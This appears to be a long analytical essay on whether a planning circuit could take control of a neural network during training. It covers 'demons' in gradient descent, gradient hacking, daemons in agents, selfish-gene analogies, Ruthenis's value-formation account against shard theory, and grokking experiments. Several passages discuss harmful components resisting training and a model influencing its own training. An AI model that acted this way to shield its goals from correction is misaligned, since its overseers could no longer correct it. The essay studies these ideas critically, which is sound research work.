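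An ordinary dense network has no load-balancing term, so nothing in its loss protects a circuit from being replaced by a better one. In a balanced mixture-of-experts model with eight experts and one expert per token, a planner confined to a single expert could process only about an eighth of the tokens in that layer. But load balancing equalises the number of tokens each expert receives and does not constrain what the experts compute. Several experts could each learn part of the same planner, and a planner in the attention layers, which process every token, would not face this limit.

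## Whether a planner could enlarge its own share

In the models of competition described so far, a circuit grows only while it reduces the remaining error. Some writers on AI safety have suggested that training could instead come to favour components that are good at persisting and expanding, even if the network would do better without them. A planner could then take over a network without being the best use of the network's parameters, and it would not need to intend to do so.

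### Patterns that steer an imperfect search

In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), johnswentworth compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface with many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, plus some random jostling, so it can miss a steep drop behind a small bump. When two bumps push it in different directions, it ends up rolling alongside one of them, and the other no longer affects its course. Over time, the ball therefore becomes more likely to be rolling beside bumps that steer it strongly. Eventually high walls hold it in a narrow, almost flat channel, although there are much lower places elsewhere.

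The essay breaks this down into an optimization process, an imperfection in its search, something that exploits the imperfection, and a feedback loop that makes the exploitation more effective. johnswentworth calls the results demons, and his examples come from outside machine learning. Chemical systems tend towards states of low free energy, but barriers between states slow them down. Early in the history of life, some chemicals happened to raise or lower those barriers in ways that produced more of themselves. In a company, managers may do what makes them look good instead of what makes money, and if they also change how the company evaluates them, their behavior becomes even less tied to profit.

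One reader asked how a demon differs from a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall, where gradient descent can get stuck anyway. johnswentworth replied that the shapes need not differ, and that he was interested in the selection among bumps. He thought such selection required a surface on which a bump that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it further on. A surface of unrelated noise would probably not produce demons. He did not know how to state the necessary conditions quantitatively.

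This argument isn't specific to planners, because a heuristic that steered training would persist too. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that a demon may or may not be an optimizer, and that demons could appear even on narrow tasks where search has no advantage. This kind of selection would therefore help planners take over only if they steered training better than heuristics do.

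### A landscape that traps gradient descent

A toy model called Tessellating Hills soon showed that such a feedback loop is possible. Gradient descent has to minimize a function of 17 variables:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ_j x_j s_j(x), with j running from 1 to 16

The first term represents the original objective, and it falls as x₀ increases. Each s_j is a pattern of hills and valleys made of five random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. Since x_j multiplies this pattern, it gets stronger as the search moves further along x_j. The constant ε is 0.0025, so the patterns hardly matter at first.

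Suppose a ridge in pattern 7 diverts some of the movement along x₀ into x₇. As x₇ increases, pattern 7 gets stronger and diverts more. The slope along x₀ is

∂L/∂x₀ = −1 + ε Σ_j x_j ∂s_j/∂x₀

and progress along x₀ stops where the two terms cancel. If pattern 7 rises by 4 per unit of x₀ at its steepest, it can stop the search by itself once x₇ reaches 100, because 0.0025 × 100 × 4 = 1.

The model ran for 5,000 steps of equal length, with every variable starting at zero and random noise about as large as the step itself. For roughly the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other variables wandered. Over the next 1,500, a combination of patterns reinforced itself and grew rapidly, after which the search stayed in one valley.

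Commenters disagreed about whether the patterns had really competed. One of them reproduced the effect with a single pattern, so there was no competition. The author was reassured to find that some other random patterns did not trap the search, and took this as a sign that selection still mattered. A reply pointed out that in one such case the ridges happened to be exactly perpendicular to x₀, and that even there progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps the search gets caught on the first suitable ridge. Another reader objected that the feedback was built in, because each pattern has a variable that strengthens it. The author agreed that the model was contrived and said it provided little evidence about how common demons are.

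The winning pattern in this model also differs from a component that grows at a network's expense. Apart from the noise, every step lowers the loss locally, and the pattern grows because its growth does too. The search still ends up somewhere worse than it might have reached. If planners behaved like this, early gains from planning could lead training into a poor design that it couldn't leave, but a planner that made the network worse would still not grow.

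### What happens to a component that raises the loss

Millidge (2023) argues in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* that under ideal gradient descent, a component working against the training objective probably could not form or, if it did, last long. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so if a component makes another part of the network produce worse outputs, the same step weakens the component's internal weights, its inputs, its connections to the other part, and that part's response to it.

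A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a harmful signal passes through three weights, each equal to w, and adds cw³ to the loss. The gradient on each weight is cw², so with very small steps

dw/dt = −cw², which gives w = 1/(1 + ct) if w starts at 1

With c = 0.1, each weight falls to 0.5 after 10 units of time and to 0.1 after 90, so the signal's strength, w³, falls to 0.125 and then to 0.001. The decline slows because the gradient shrinks along with the weights, but weight decay would remove what remains of the signal.

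Millidge also stresses that gradient descent gives no credit for what a component did earlier or might do later. This is an important difference from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983, which commenters on these essays often bring up. Eurisko kept a score of each heuristic's worth, and one heuristic got a very high score by listing itself as the discoverer of others. Gradient descent keeps no such score for a circuit to change, because each step computes the effect on the loss afresh.

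Practical training departs from the ideal in several ways, most of which Millidge thinks would be visible without a detailed understanding of the network's circuits. But Millidge allows that a harmful component might last for an entire training run if the loss hardly depended on its weights. The argument also assumes that the network's outputs don't affect its later training data, which is false in reinforcement learning, where a model might in principle act to influence its own training.

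Millidge's view comes partly from trying and failing to build a self-protecting component by hand, though Millidge admits that this could reflect too little creativity. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that a group discussion produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These failures are weak evidence, because training might find arrangements that people would not think of. The reasoning about gradients is stronger, at least for a component whose net effect is harmful.

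### Suppression by the rest of the system

Jessica Taylor asked what an efficient agent would do about harmful parts of itself. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, the first of her two posts from 2017, describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens might offer a design for a rocket that reaches Neptune but then serves their own purposes. But because the agent runs the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn everything the aliens know. It could then choose the best design itself and ignore their advice, leaving them no influence.

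This fails if a subagent knows something that the agent cannot extract from it. In Taylor's example, a design works only if a hash function maps it to a string beginning with 100 zeros. Checking a design is easy, but finding one that works by trial would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, attempts. A subagent that already knows a working design can offer a treacherous one, and an agent that cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery will accept it.

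Problems like this are why Taylor, in her second post, expected even maximally efficient agents to need an immune system against daemons. She compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer that took over a whale could not gather food, and it would need defences against its own cancers, so anything that succeeds in living as whales do needs such defences. She worried that the resources needed for defence might multiply. If every level of a society, from the whole world down to the individual, used 10% more resources to guard against the level below, the total would rise by much more than 10%. Ten such increases multiplied together would make it 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as high. One reader doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

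Taylor's argument applies only loosely to a network in training, which is not an agent with goals to defend. Gradient descent weakens whatever raises the loss, so the other circuits don't have to detect a harmful planner. Self-serving reasoning also uses up capacity. *Open question*, a post about whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon, considers a circuit in which a daemon uses complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well. Replacing that reasoning with the answer "yes" would make the circuit smaller and ensure it always predicted well. The post does not settle the question, and ordinary training doesn't find the smallest possible circuit. But weight decay would tend to remove reasoning that contributes nothing to the output.

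### Why selfish genes can spread

Genetics provides the best evidence that parts of an optimized system can spread at the expense of the whole. *Genes did misalignment first* (Elmore, 2025) compares this with neural networks. In sexual reproduction, a gene variant normally has a 50% chance of getting into each egg or sperm cell, so it spreads mainly by helping the organism reproduce. Some variants get into more than half of these cells, which biologists call meiotic drive. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype in effect poisons sperm that lack it. Sperm that carry it swim badly, but it kills their competitors, so it spreads even though it makes mice less fit.

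Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, work out when this pays. In their model, a selfish gene distorts some trait of the organism and so reduces its number of offspring by a fraction c. In return, a parent with one copy of the gene passes it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the offspring instead of half. The gene spreads when

c < t(1 − c)

If t is 0.5, the gene reaches 75% of the offspring, and it can spread even if it reduces how many offspring the organism has by up to a third. If t is zero, the condition becomes c < 0, so the gene spreads only if it benefits the organism.

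Gradient descent is like the case where t is zero. A network has one set of weights, which each training step adjusts according to the loss. No lottery determines which circuits appear in the next version of the network, so a circuit cannot gain by influencing one.

Selfish DNA can also spread by copying itself. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome, in many cases by making extra copies. They make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants, although most insertions appear to be fairly harmless. Transposable elements therefore have a very large resource share but probably a much smaller control share. Gradient descent has no operation that copies a circuit into other weights, so a planner could spread to another part of the network only if the weights there developed the same computation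 through their own gradients.

Another condition is separate inheritance. Plants usually inherit mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, only through the egg. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant puts more resources into its eggs, even though this harms genes that would have been passed on through pollen. By contrast, a network's weights all pass to the next training step together and, unless engineers freeze some of them, all change in response to the same loss.

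Ågren and Clark add that selfish elements generally need sex and outbreeding, which carry them into new family lines. In an asexual line, a harmful element stays with the same genes, and lines without it do better. Networks resemble the asexual case because engineers normally copy a whole network and are less likely to copy one that performs badly. The biological rule has exceptions. *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* cites recent discoveries of selfish elements in species that do not always outbreed. As its title indicates, such an element can benefit its host.

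Selfish genes often fail even in conditions that suit them. In Scott and West's model, a gene that suppresses the distortion spreads whenever suppression reduces the organism's offspring by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces offspring by 2%, only distortions that reduce them by less than 2% escape it. Selection also tends to strengthen a weak distorter, which makes suppression more likely. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly and found that suppressors were limiting a sperm-killing gene complex. But suppression is not inevitable. *Ancient gene drives* discusses drives that may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years, and a review by Presgraves (2026) concludes that meiotic drive is more common than biologists used to think.

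Elmore regards recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, as the main thing that keeps genes working for the organism. It prevents lasting alliances because the variants that accompany any given one change unpredictably. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart, so the same circuits can adapt to one another throughout training, although a commenter suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might do something similar to recombination. This mutual adaptation would be more worrying if circuits could bias their own transmission, which is what makes selfish alliances advantageous among genes.

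Elmore also describes circuits that resist change because disturbing them would increase the loss. A planner could become one of these if other circuits came to rely on its output. Gradient descent might then preserve it even if a network trained from scratch would do better with a smaller planner or none. This dependence could protect the planner's existing share, but further growth would still have to lower the loss.

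## Whether a planner directs the heuristics or serves them

A planner might gain control without growing. If every heuristic used it to work out how to reach some goal, most of the network's behaviour would depend on the planner, but the heuristics would still set the goals. Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether this arrangement would last. They argue mostly from how training works and from examples of human motivation, so a concrete example helps show what each side predicts.

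Suppose training has given an agent a fear of spiders, so that it backs away whenever it sees one nearby. The agent can also plan routes, and it has to get from a gate to a house. The path through a shed takes four minutes and the path around the garden takes seven, but spiders live in the shed. The agent goes around the garden before it has seen any spiders. The fear has somehow affected the plan, but the detour alone doesn't show how.

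### Why the heuristics come first

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* gives the most detailed account of how a planner could come to direct the heuristics. It begins with an agent whose heuristics already earn a good part of the possible reward, perhaps half.

Ruthenis thinks heuristics get this head start because gradient descent is greedy. Each update follows the steepest improvement available, so training cannot build a complete world model before attaching behaviour to it. The concepts in a world model also build on simpler ones, and what training rewards may be too abstract for the network to represent early on, much as Stone Age people had no concept of a gene. Training therefore attaches responses to whatever the network can already recognise. A rule for closing the eyes in bright light can form almost at once, but a rule about cats can form only once the network can detect cats. Once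 enough of these rules work, little error remains from which the network could learn a rule about the real objective, an effect known as gradient starvation.

In the spider case, the network might have learned to back away because bites reduced the reward, at a time when it could detect spiders but had no representation of a bite.

### How heuristics would use a planner

On this account, the heuristics eventually come to share a world model, because pooling information improves their predictions. Circuits that detect cats and mice, for example, are more accurate together, since a cat makes a mouse less likely to be nearby. The heuristics also need a way to settle conflicts, and Ruthenis proposes a shared channel that carries an activation strength for each one. The strengths can be on different scales, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength ranges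 from 30 to 500.

If the environment is too complex for fixed responses, training then builds a planner. Ruthenis describes it as a function that takes the world model, some quantity x in it and a target value d, and returns the actions a that bring the quantity closest to the target:

a\* = argmin_a |x(a) − d|

This formula can take any goal that the world model can represent, as in johnswentworth's version of general search. Ruthenis suggests that the planner might grow out of the mechanism that settles conflicts, a single heuristic, or the network's model of how humans think, but doesn't commit to any of these. A commenter arguing from shard theory, a rival account of learned motivation, favoured the heuristics as the source. A network shouldn't need separate routines for grasping a cup of juice and a cup of milk, or five circuits that each compute whether the far side of the room is reachable.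 Routines shared between heuristics might gradually generalise into a planner.

Ruthenis thinks that giving the planner the training objective as its goal would usually make the agent worse at first, because the heuristics hold practical knowledge that the world model lacks, and a planner that bypassed them would lose it. Building an explicit representation of the objective could also take many updates. The planner would contribute nothing during that time, so gradient descent would not keep building the representation. Connecting the planner to the existing heuristics improves the agent much sooner.

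Ruthenis lists three places where a heuristic could then intervene. The fear of spiders could add "no spiders" to the goal that the planner receives. It could act on the search, so that the agent never considers routes through the shed. Or it could override the result, so that the agent plans to go through the shed but then stops at the door. He expects a mixture of all three, because he thinks people show them all.

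### From many heuristics to explicit goals

In Ruthenis's account, the planner at first only does what the heuristics require, then begins to infer what they are for. It can observe which heuristics fire together, or run the world model on imaginary situations and record how the heuristics respond. Ruthenis thinks it would be quicker for training to improve the planner's ability to infer these purposes than to make each heuristic readable to the planner, which would take many updates per heuristic.

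The planner then combines the inferred purposes, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. Suppose one heuristic keeps the agent two metres away from spiders and another keeps it out of long grass. Both reduce the risk of a bite, so the planner may infer the goal "avoid bites". It then pursues that goal directly and ignores the two rules when following them wouldn't help prevent bites. If the agent learns that the spiders in the shed are harmless, for example, it will go through the shed despite the first rule.

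Some purposes have no common aim that the planner can find. Ruthenis suggests that it would then treat the activation strengths as costs and look for the plan with the lowest expected total:

minimise Σ_i D_i(plan)

where D_i is the strength with which heuristic i would fire if the agent followed the plan. If each minute of walking counts 1 and an encounter with spiders counts 5, the shed costs 4 + 5 = 9 and the garden costs 7, so the agent takes the garden path.

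The outcome can depend on the order of events. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys looking at spiders, enjoys reading about them, and wants to flee when one is near, all equally strongly. In a country with few spiders, the person mostly acts on the first two tendencies, which may combine into "I like spiders". If the person later moves somewhere full of spiders, the fear has to compete with an established value, and might survive only as a preference for watching from a distance. Someone who encountered spiders from the start might have become much less fond of them.

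Ruthenis gives three reasons why compilation would continue. An agent whose heuristics take turns directing the planner will often undo its own work, consulting a long list of separate rules is slow, and rules tied to familiar details fail in unfamiliar surroundings. In the limit of infinite training, he expects the parameters to represent the unified goal explicitly and the heuristics to become passive entries in the world model. But he expects the agent to become superintelligent long before then and to influence how training changes its parameters.

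Most of the compilation happens while the network runs, without any change to its weights, so a planner could replace the heuristics' goals without having to grow. But it would need somewhere to keep its conclusions. A language model could keep them in the text it writes, whereas a feed-forward network that handled each input separately would have to derive them again each time. Ruthenis notes a related difference between people and models with fixed weights. People form new habits around a compiled value, and the old habits may fade because the new ones now get the reinforcement. A model with fixed weights keeps its original heuristics, so it could undo a mistaken compilation and start again.

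### Shard theory: planning as a tool

In shard theory, the goals remain in the heuristics. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast about AI alignment, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, and introduces Quintin Pope as one of its leading researchers. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Simple shards resemble reflexes, such as reaching for a lollipop when it comes into view. With a good world model, a shard can also respond to predicted events, so the lollipop shard might favour walking to the next room to get one, or even choosing a career that pays enough to buy many.

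Shards influence planning through bids, which raise or lower the chance that the agent adopts a plan. In the spider case, the shard for getting home bids 4 against the shed and 7 against the garden, and the fear shard bids another 5 against the shed. The totals are again 9 and 7, so an agent whose planner has turned the fear into an explicit penalty would choose the same path as an agent whose fear still bids on each plan, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them walk home.

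Seeing the agent suppress its fear doesn't help decide between the two accounts either, because shard theory also allows an agent to reason its way past a particular heuristic. Some shards can outweigh others, and several might support a plan to get rid of the fear, as when a person seeks therapy. Shard theory differs from Ruthenis's account in holding that other learned motivations overrule the heuristic, with the planner as their instrument.

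### The dispute over loss of control

The commenter who argued from shard theory praised much of *Value Formation* but saw no reason why heuristics should "lose control" to the planner. If heuristics learned to direct planning machinery in the first place, more general shards could also direct the work of interpreting the others. The commenter also thought Ruthenis relied too much on what selection would favour and said too little about what gradient descent does to a particular network. For instance, an agent can make consistent trade-offs between ice cream and diamonds without any component optimising for a single quantity everywhere.

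Ruthenis replied that he no longer thought a collection of shards would want to compile itself, and he attributed the tendency to training instead. He argued that a planner pursuing the training objective could derive any useful heuristic, so with enough time it would perform at least as well as any fixed collection of shards, and it would adapt better to new surroundings. He suggested that the practical design is probably a set of shards for speed, with a planner above them for strategy and unfamiliar situations.

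This reply shows that a governing planner would improve performance, but not that gradient descent would produce one, and Ruthenis says he isn't claiming that training would select such a mind. The reply also assumes the planner has time to derive the heuristics, which a single forward pass may not provide.

Another commenter raised a difficulty that seems to me more serious — one that comes from Ruthenis's own premises.

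By the time heuristics direct a planner, the agent may already have little training error left. Gradient descent would then do little to make the heuristics' goals explicit, and the heuristics would keep directing the planner, much as shard theory predicts.

Ruthenis answered that this depends on how varied the training is. An agent that learns the norms of one society can do well by following them, and its learning may stop there. If training keeps moving it to societies with other norms, the old rules keep failing, and the agent gains from working out that the norms were there to make people happy. In an invented example, heuristics that earn 98% of the possible reward leave at most 2 points for compilation to add, while heuristics that earn 60% in each new society leave up to 40. The variety that makes a planner worth building would therefore also help it take over the goals, but only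 if the heuristics couldn't adapt to the new societies by directing the planner themselves.

The same commenter asked why the goals already in use would not prevent compilation, since each call to the planner on behalf of a heuristic might act as a subagent, an agent within the agent, and block changes that threatened its goal. Ruthenis replied that most calls are too narrow for this. For example, a call to find an escape from certain death only has to return an escape plan, not protect the tendency that triggered it. He agreed that compilation can stop partway, as in people who keep to moral rules and distrust abstract arguments for breaking them. So even on his account, a planner might govern some goals while heuristics still governed the rest.

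### Whether there is a compact planner at all

Both accounts assume a planner that is separable in principle from the heuristics. A critic rejected that assumption in a related exchange with Ruthenis, arguing that planning consists of ordinary, unreflective steps chained together using working memory, and that it succeeds because the network can draw on a huge store of facts and skills. On this view, no compact search algorithm exists apart from that store, and the connections used in planning cannot be separated from those used in social behaviour or aesthetic preference.

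The shard theorist commenting under *Value Formation* held a milder version, in which the planner itself might be a set of heuristics useful for many goals. These might include checking recent memory for relevant information, or suggesting five candidate outcomes for the shards to rank. Ruthenis maintained that the search procedure is distinct from the knowledge it uses. On this view, the world model would be far more complex than the procedure for consulting it, which would be fairly simple and roughly the same for every goal.

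In the spider case, the agent might remember that the shed door leads to the yard, that the yard adjoins the house, and that sheds have spiders. Each memory calls up the next, and the unpleasant memory of spiders diverts the chain of memories towards the garden. The agent is still planning, because it compares the futures it represents, but the comparison is spread over the same connections that store what it knows about sheds and spiders.

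Existing measurements don't show whether a planner directs the heuristics or serves them. The overlap that Li and Subramani found between circuits for different tasks could also appear if the blocks they ablated contained a compact planner. Better evidence for such a planner would be a small set of weights whose removal impaired planning towards many unrelated goals but left simple reactions intact.

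### Several planners in one network

A network might also contain more than one planner. *Selection processes for subagents*, a self-described set of rough thoughts, suggests several ways training could produce them.

Lack of time could push a network to prepare several plans in parallel. An animal that meets a predator may have to decide quickly whether to fight or flee, before it knows how strong the predator is. It could prepare both plans at once and choose between them when it finds out. The post proposes a test in which a network receives nearly everything it needs at the start, but receives the fact that determines the right plan only at the last layer. If the time pressure is strong, the earlier layers should contain separate machinery for each plan, and the last layer should do little more than select one.

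Training may also find separate planners more easily than a single shared one. Suppose a planner for one goal has 40 parameters that must take particular values, and switching between planners takes another 5 per goal. Four specialised planners need 180. If the goals are so different that a single circuit for all four would need 200, training is more likely to find the specialised ones. But if the goals differ only in their targets, a shared planner needs 40 parameters plus 5 for each goal, or 60 in total.

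Goals that change independently could have a similar effect. If food is always scarce but predators come and go, adding a system for hiding may be easier for an animal than rebuilding its system for finding food. According to the post, networks that have to predict several people at once might also learn a model of each person's choices and later use those models in their own decisions. A planner that proposes plans might also work better alongside another that looks for flaws in them.

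Conflicting goals do not prove that there are several planners. A commenter on the post pointed out that a complete future is too complicated to hold in mind, so preferences apply to particular aspects of it. The walk through the shed is attractive because it is the quick way home, but unattractive because it goes past spiders. One planner could produce both judgements by attending to different aspects of the same route.

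Whether duplicate planners merge probably depends on whether the network needs them at the same time. An agent that never plans a route and an escape at once could use one planner for both, if it could change the planner's goal. The post suggests that an organism with more time could reuse its machinery in this way. In a feed-forward network, a single set of weights cannot search for two different goals in one pass, so duplicates are more likely to last. A transformer could share a planner more easily, because it could in principle use the same weights for different goals at different tokens.

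A planner that serves many goals from the start of training may learn faster than separate planners would and prevent them from forming. Once two planners work well on their own inputs, weight decay still favours merging them, but only if one can take over the other's inputs with a few new connections. Even planners that never merge could share a world model, so the duplicated part might be small.

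### What interventions should do to the detour

The accounts predict the same detour but different results when a researcher alters the network. The researcher could ablate the planner, or replace its goal input with one recorded when the agent was heading for a well and spiders were irrelevant. The shed is also on the shortest route to the well. The researcher could also ablate only the fear heuristic.

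| Account | Ablate the planner | Replace its goal input | Ablate the fear heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics direct the planner (shard theory, and the early stage for Ruthenis) | No planned route, but the agent still backs away from spiders | The agent heads for the well and still makes a detour, unless the fear acts only through the goal input | The agent goes through the shed |
| The planner governs (the late stage for Ruthenis) | No planned route, and little or no backing away | The agent heads for the well through the shed | The agent still makes a detour |
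| No compact planner | No single part to remove; each ablation spoils some routes and some reactions | No single input to replace; a change redirects only some steps | Some route-finding suffers as well |
| Separate planners for routes and escapes | Without the route planner, the agent can still plan an escape | The agent heads for the well, and its escape plans stay the same | The detour remains if the escape planner has its own goal of avoiding spiders |

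Ablating the planner gives little evidence about whether the planner or the heuristics set the goals. In the first two rows, the planned route disappears, so the planner's control share over route-finding is close to 100% whether or not it directs the heuristics. The reaction to a visible spider, which remains after ablation, is more informative, but a planner that directs the heuristics could leave fast reactions in place for emergencies, as in the mixed design that Ruthenis came to favour.

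Replacing the goal input has a similar weakness. If the fear worked by adding "no spiders" to that input, the replacement would erase that addition, and the agent would go through the shed just as it would if the planner directed the heuristics. Ablating the fear heuristic separates these cases. The detour should disappear if the heuristic supplies the goal on every run and remain if the planner has stored the goal, although a backup circuit for the fear could also preserve the detour.

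Shard theory and Ruthenis make the same predictions for a network early in training, so the experiment would have to test the network at several stages. If ablating the fear removed the detour early in training but not later, and the researcher found no backup circuit, the planner would probably have taken over the goal. If the detour still depended on the heuristic after long and varied training, that would favour shard theory.

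## What happened when general and specialised circuits competed

Several groups have tracked a general circuit and a specialised one in the same small network during training. In these experiments, the general circuit computes an answer from the input, while the specialised one retrieves answers stored in the weights. Neither circuit plans, because neither compares possible actions. But the general circuit, like a planner, can handle inputs that the stored answers don't cover, so the experiments can test some of the arguments about which kind of circuit comes to dominate.

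### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Researchers usually study grokking on a small arithmetic task. Adding two numbers modulo 113 gives 113², or 12,769, possible sums, and the network trains on only some of them. It soon memorises those, but gets the others right only much later. By then it scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly as

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k runs over a few frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, some of the cosines are usually well below 1, so the total is lower.

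The switch is puzzling because the memorised answers already fit the training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to efficiency, the size of the logits that a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Even after a network gets every training example right, larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss by making the network more confident, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2 to produce certain logits and the general circuit needs a norm of 1. If the penalty is half the squared norm, it is 2 for the memorising circuit and 0.5 for the general one. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even if the network's answers to the training examples stay the same.

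Varma and colleagues simulated this competition with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorising, that gave the same answers on the training data and different answers elsewhere. Gradient descent could change only the strength of each table's output. When the general table had the lower norm but learned more slowly, the memorising table grew first. The general table began to grow substantially at about step 2,500 and then replaced it. When the general table had the higher norm, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the general one was at least as strong from the start, so there was no late switch.

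### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every new training example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its norm should stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that contained only one of the two circuits. To get memorising circuits, they gave the training sums random answers. To get general circuits, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the cosine formula. At a fixed logit size, the memorising circuits' norm rose with the size of the dataset and the general circuits' norm did not. Individual runs varied a lot, and a few memorising circuits were more efficient than general ones.

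The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, above which the general circuit should win. This resembles the handover condition, but efficiency here is measured by weight norm, as Vendrov had proposed, rather than by description length.

The theory also predicts that a general circuit can disappear. Varma and colleagues took networks that had trained on all 12,769 sums and continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking, while accuracy on the training sums stayed at 100%. The networks lost the general rule because memorising so few sums required less norm, even though the subsets contained only sums they had already learned and that fit the rule. Fine-tuning on a narrow range of situations might similarly replace a planner with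 heuristics, even if the planner was still giving the right answers.

An established general circuit survived on less data than a new one needed. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70% accuracy on the remaining sums. Networks that already had the general circuit kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums. The critical size therefore depends partly on what a network has already learned. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

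### Takeover or mixture

The more efficient circuit need not take everything. Varma and colleagues analyse circuits that give identical logits on the training data, where circuit i has strength w_i and needs norm P_i to reach a strength of 1. They assume that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by some factor multiplies its output by that factor to the power κ. In a simple feed-forward network without offsets, κ is the number of layers. The weight penalty is then proportional to

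Σ_i (w_i^(1/κ) P_i)²

and the best allocation depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit should produce the whole output. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)). When the general circuit needs half the norm of the memorising one, the shares are:

| κ | General circuit | Memorising circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
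| 2 or more | 100% | 0% |

The rows for 1 and 2 match the two-pathway model, where single weights led to an 80–20 split and pairs to a complete takeover. Competition between deeper circuits should therefore be more likely to end with one taking over completely.

Real transformers sometimes ended with mixtures of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with accuracy on unseen sums well above zero but below 100%. One example levelled off at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, perhaps because training had found an even more efficient version of the general circuit. These mixtures are a little surprising, because a network with several layers of weights might be expected to have a high κ. One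 possible reason is that the theorem requires both circuits to give identical logits on every training example, whereas a real network could memorise some sums and compute others.

In this account, weight decay makes efficiency matter, but its strength should not change which circuit is more efficient. As predicted, the dataset size at which networks lost the general rule was almost the same at every strength tested. However, other researchers have observed grokking without any weight decay, usually after longer training. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but they did not test this.

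They also caution that the sudden switch depends on a gap between quick, inefficient circuits and slow, efficient ones, with nothing in between. Language models contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. A planner would probably also have intermediate forms, such as a circuit that looks one step ahead, so it might replace heuristics gradually.

### Six neurons out of a thousand

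In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) measured how much of a network the general circuit occupies after it outcompetes the specialised one. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network had to learn from the examples.

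After training, Merrill and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could without changing the network's predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. This left six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The same procedure left far more when applied before the network generalised. The remaining neurons had about the same average norm as the rest until shortly before the network generalised, when their norm grew rapidly. Most of the other neurons' weights shrank towards zero.

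The general circuit thus used less than 1% of the neurons (its resource share) but probably controlled close to 100% of the predictions (its control share). The handover condition would allow a planner to take over in the same way, without filling the network.

Eight neurons are enough to recognise each of the 2³ combinations of three numbers separately, and Merrill and colleagues found a way to do the task with six. Training with weight decay produced a small solution but not the smallest, since one with four neurons exists and none of the runs found it.

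The earlier, larger network was "not exactly memorizing" either. In a separate experiment on modular addition, accuracy on unseen sums was above chance before grokking. It matched the fraction of those sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the stored result, for example by using 7 + 8 to answer 8 + 7. For division, where the order matters, accuracy on unseen examples was close to zero at that stage. The losing circuit in the addition network apparently combined stored answers with a simple heuristic, which makes the contest slightly more like one between a planner and heuristics.

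### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

In-context learning involves a more flexible kind of general circuit. A model infers a rule from examples in its prompt and applies it without changing its weights. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) claim in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that transformers can learn to do this by running a form of gradient descent inside the forward pass.

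They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each item s_t is a list of numbers, and the next one is approximately W s_t for some table of numbers W. The transformer doesn't receive W, so it has to estimate it from the sequence so far. One way to do so is to choose the table Φ with the lowest squared error on the earlier items:

L(Φ) = Σ_i ½‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖²

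If Φ starts at zero, a single gradient step of size η leads to the prediction

Φs_t = η Σ_i s_{i+1}(s_i · s_t)

An attention head can compute this sum if its attention weights are not required to add up to one, as they usually are. The head compares the current item with each earlier item, then adds up the items that followed those earlier ones, weighting each by how similar the item before it is to the current item. The table Φ exists only implicitly in the activations and never appears in the network's weights.

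In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the last. The known pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). With η = 0.1, one step gives Φ = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for the next number is 4. A second step gives Φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6. A third gives Φ = 1.75 and a prediction of 7, close to the right answer of 8.

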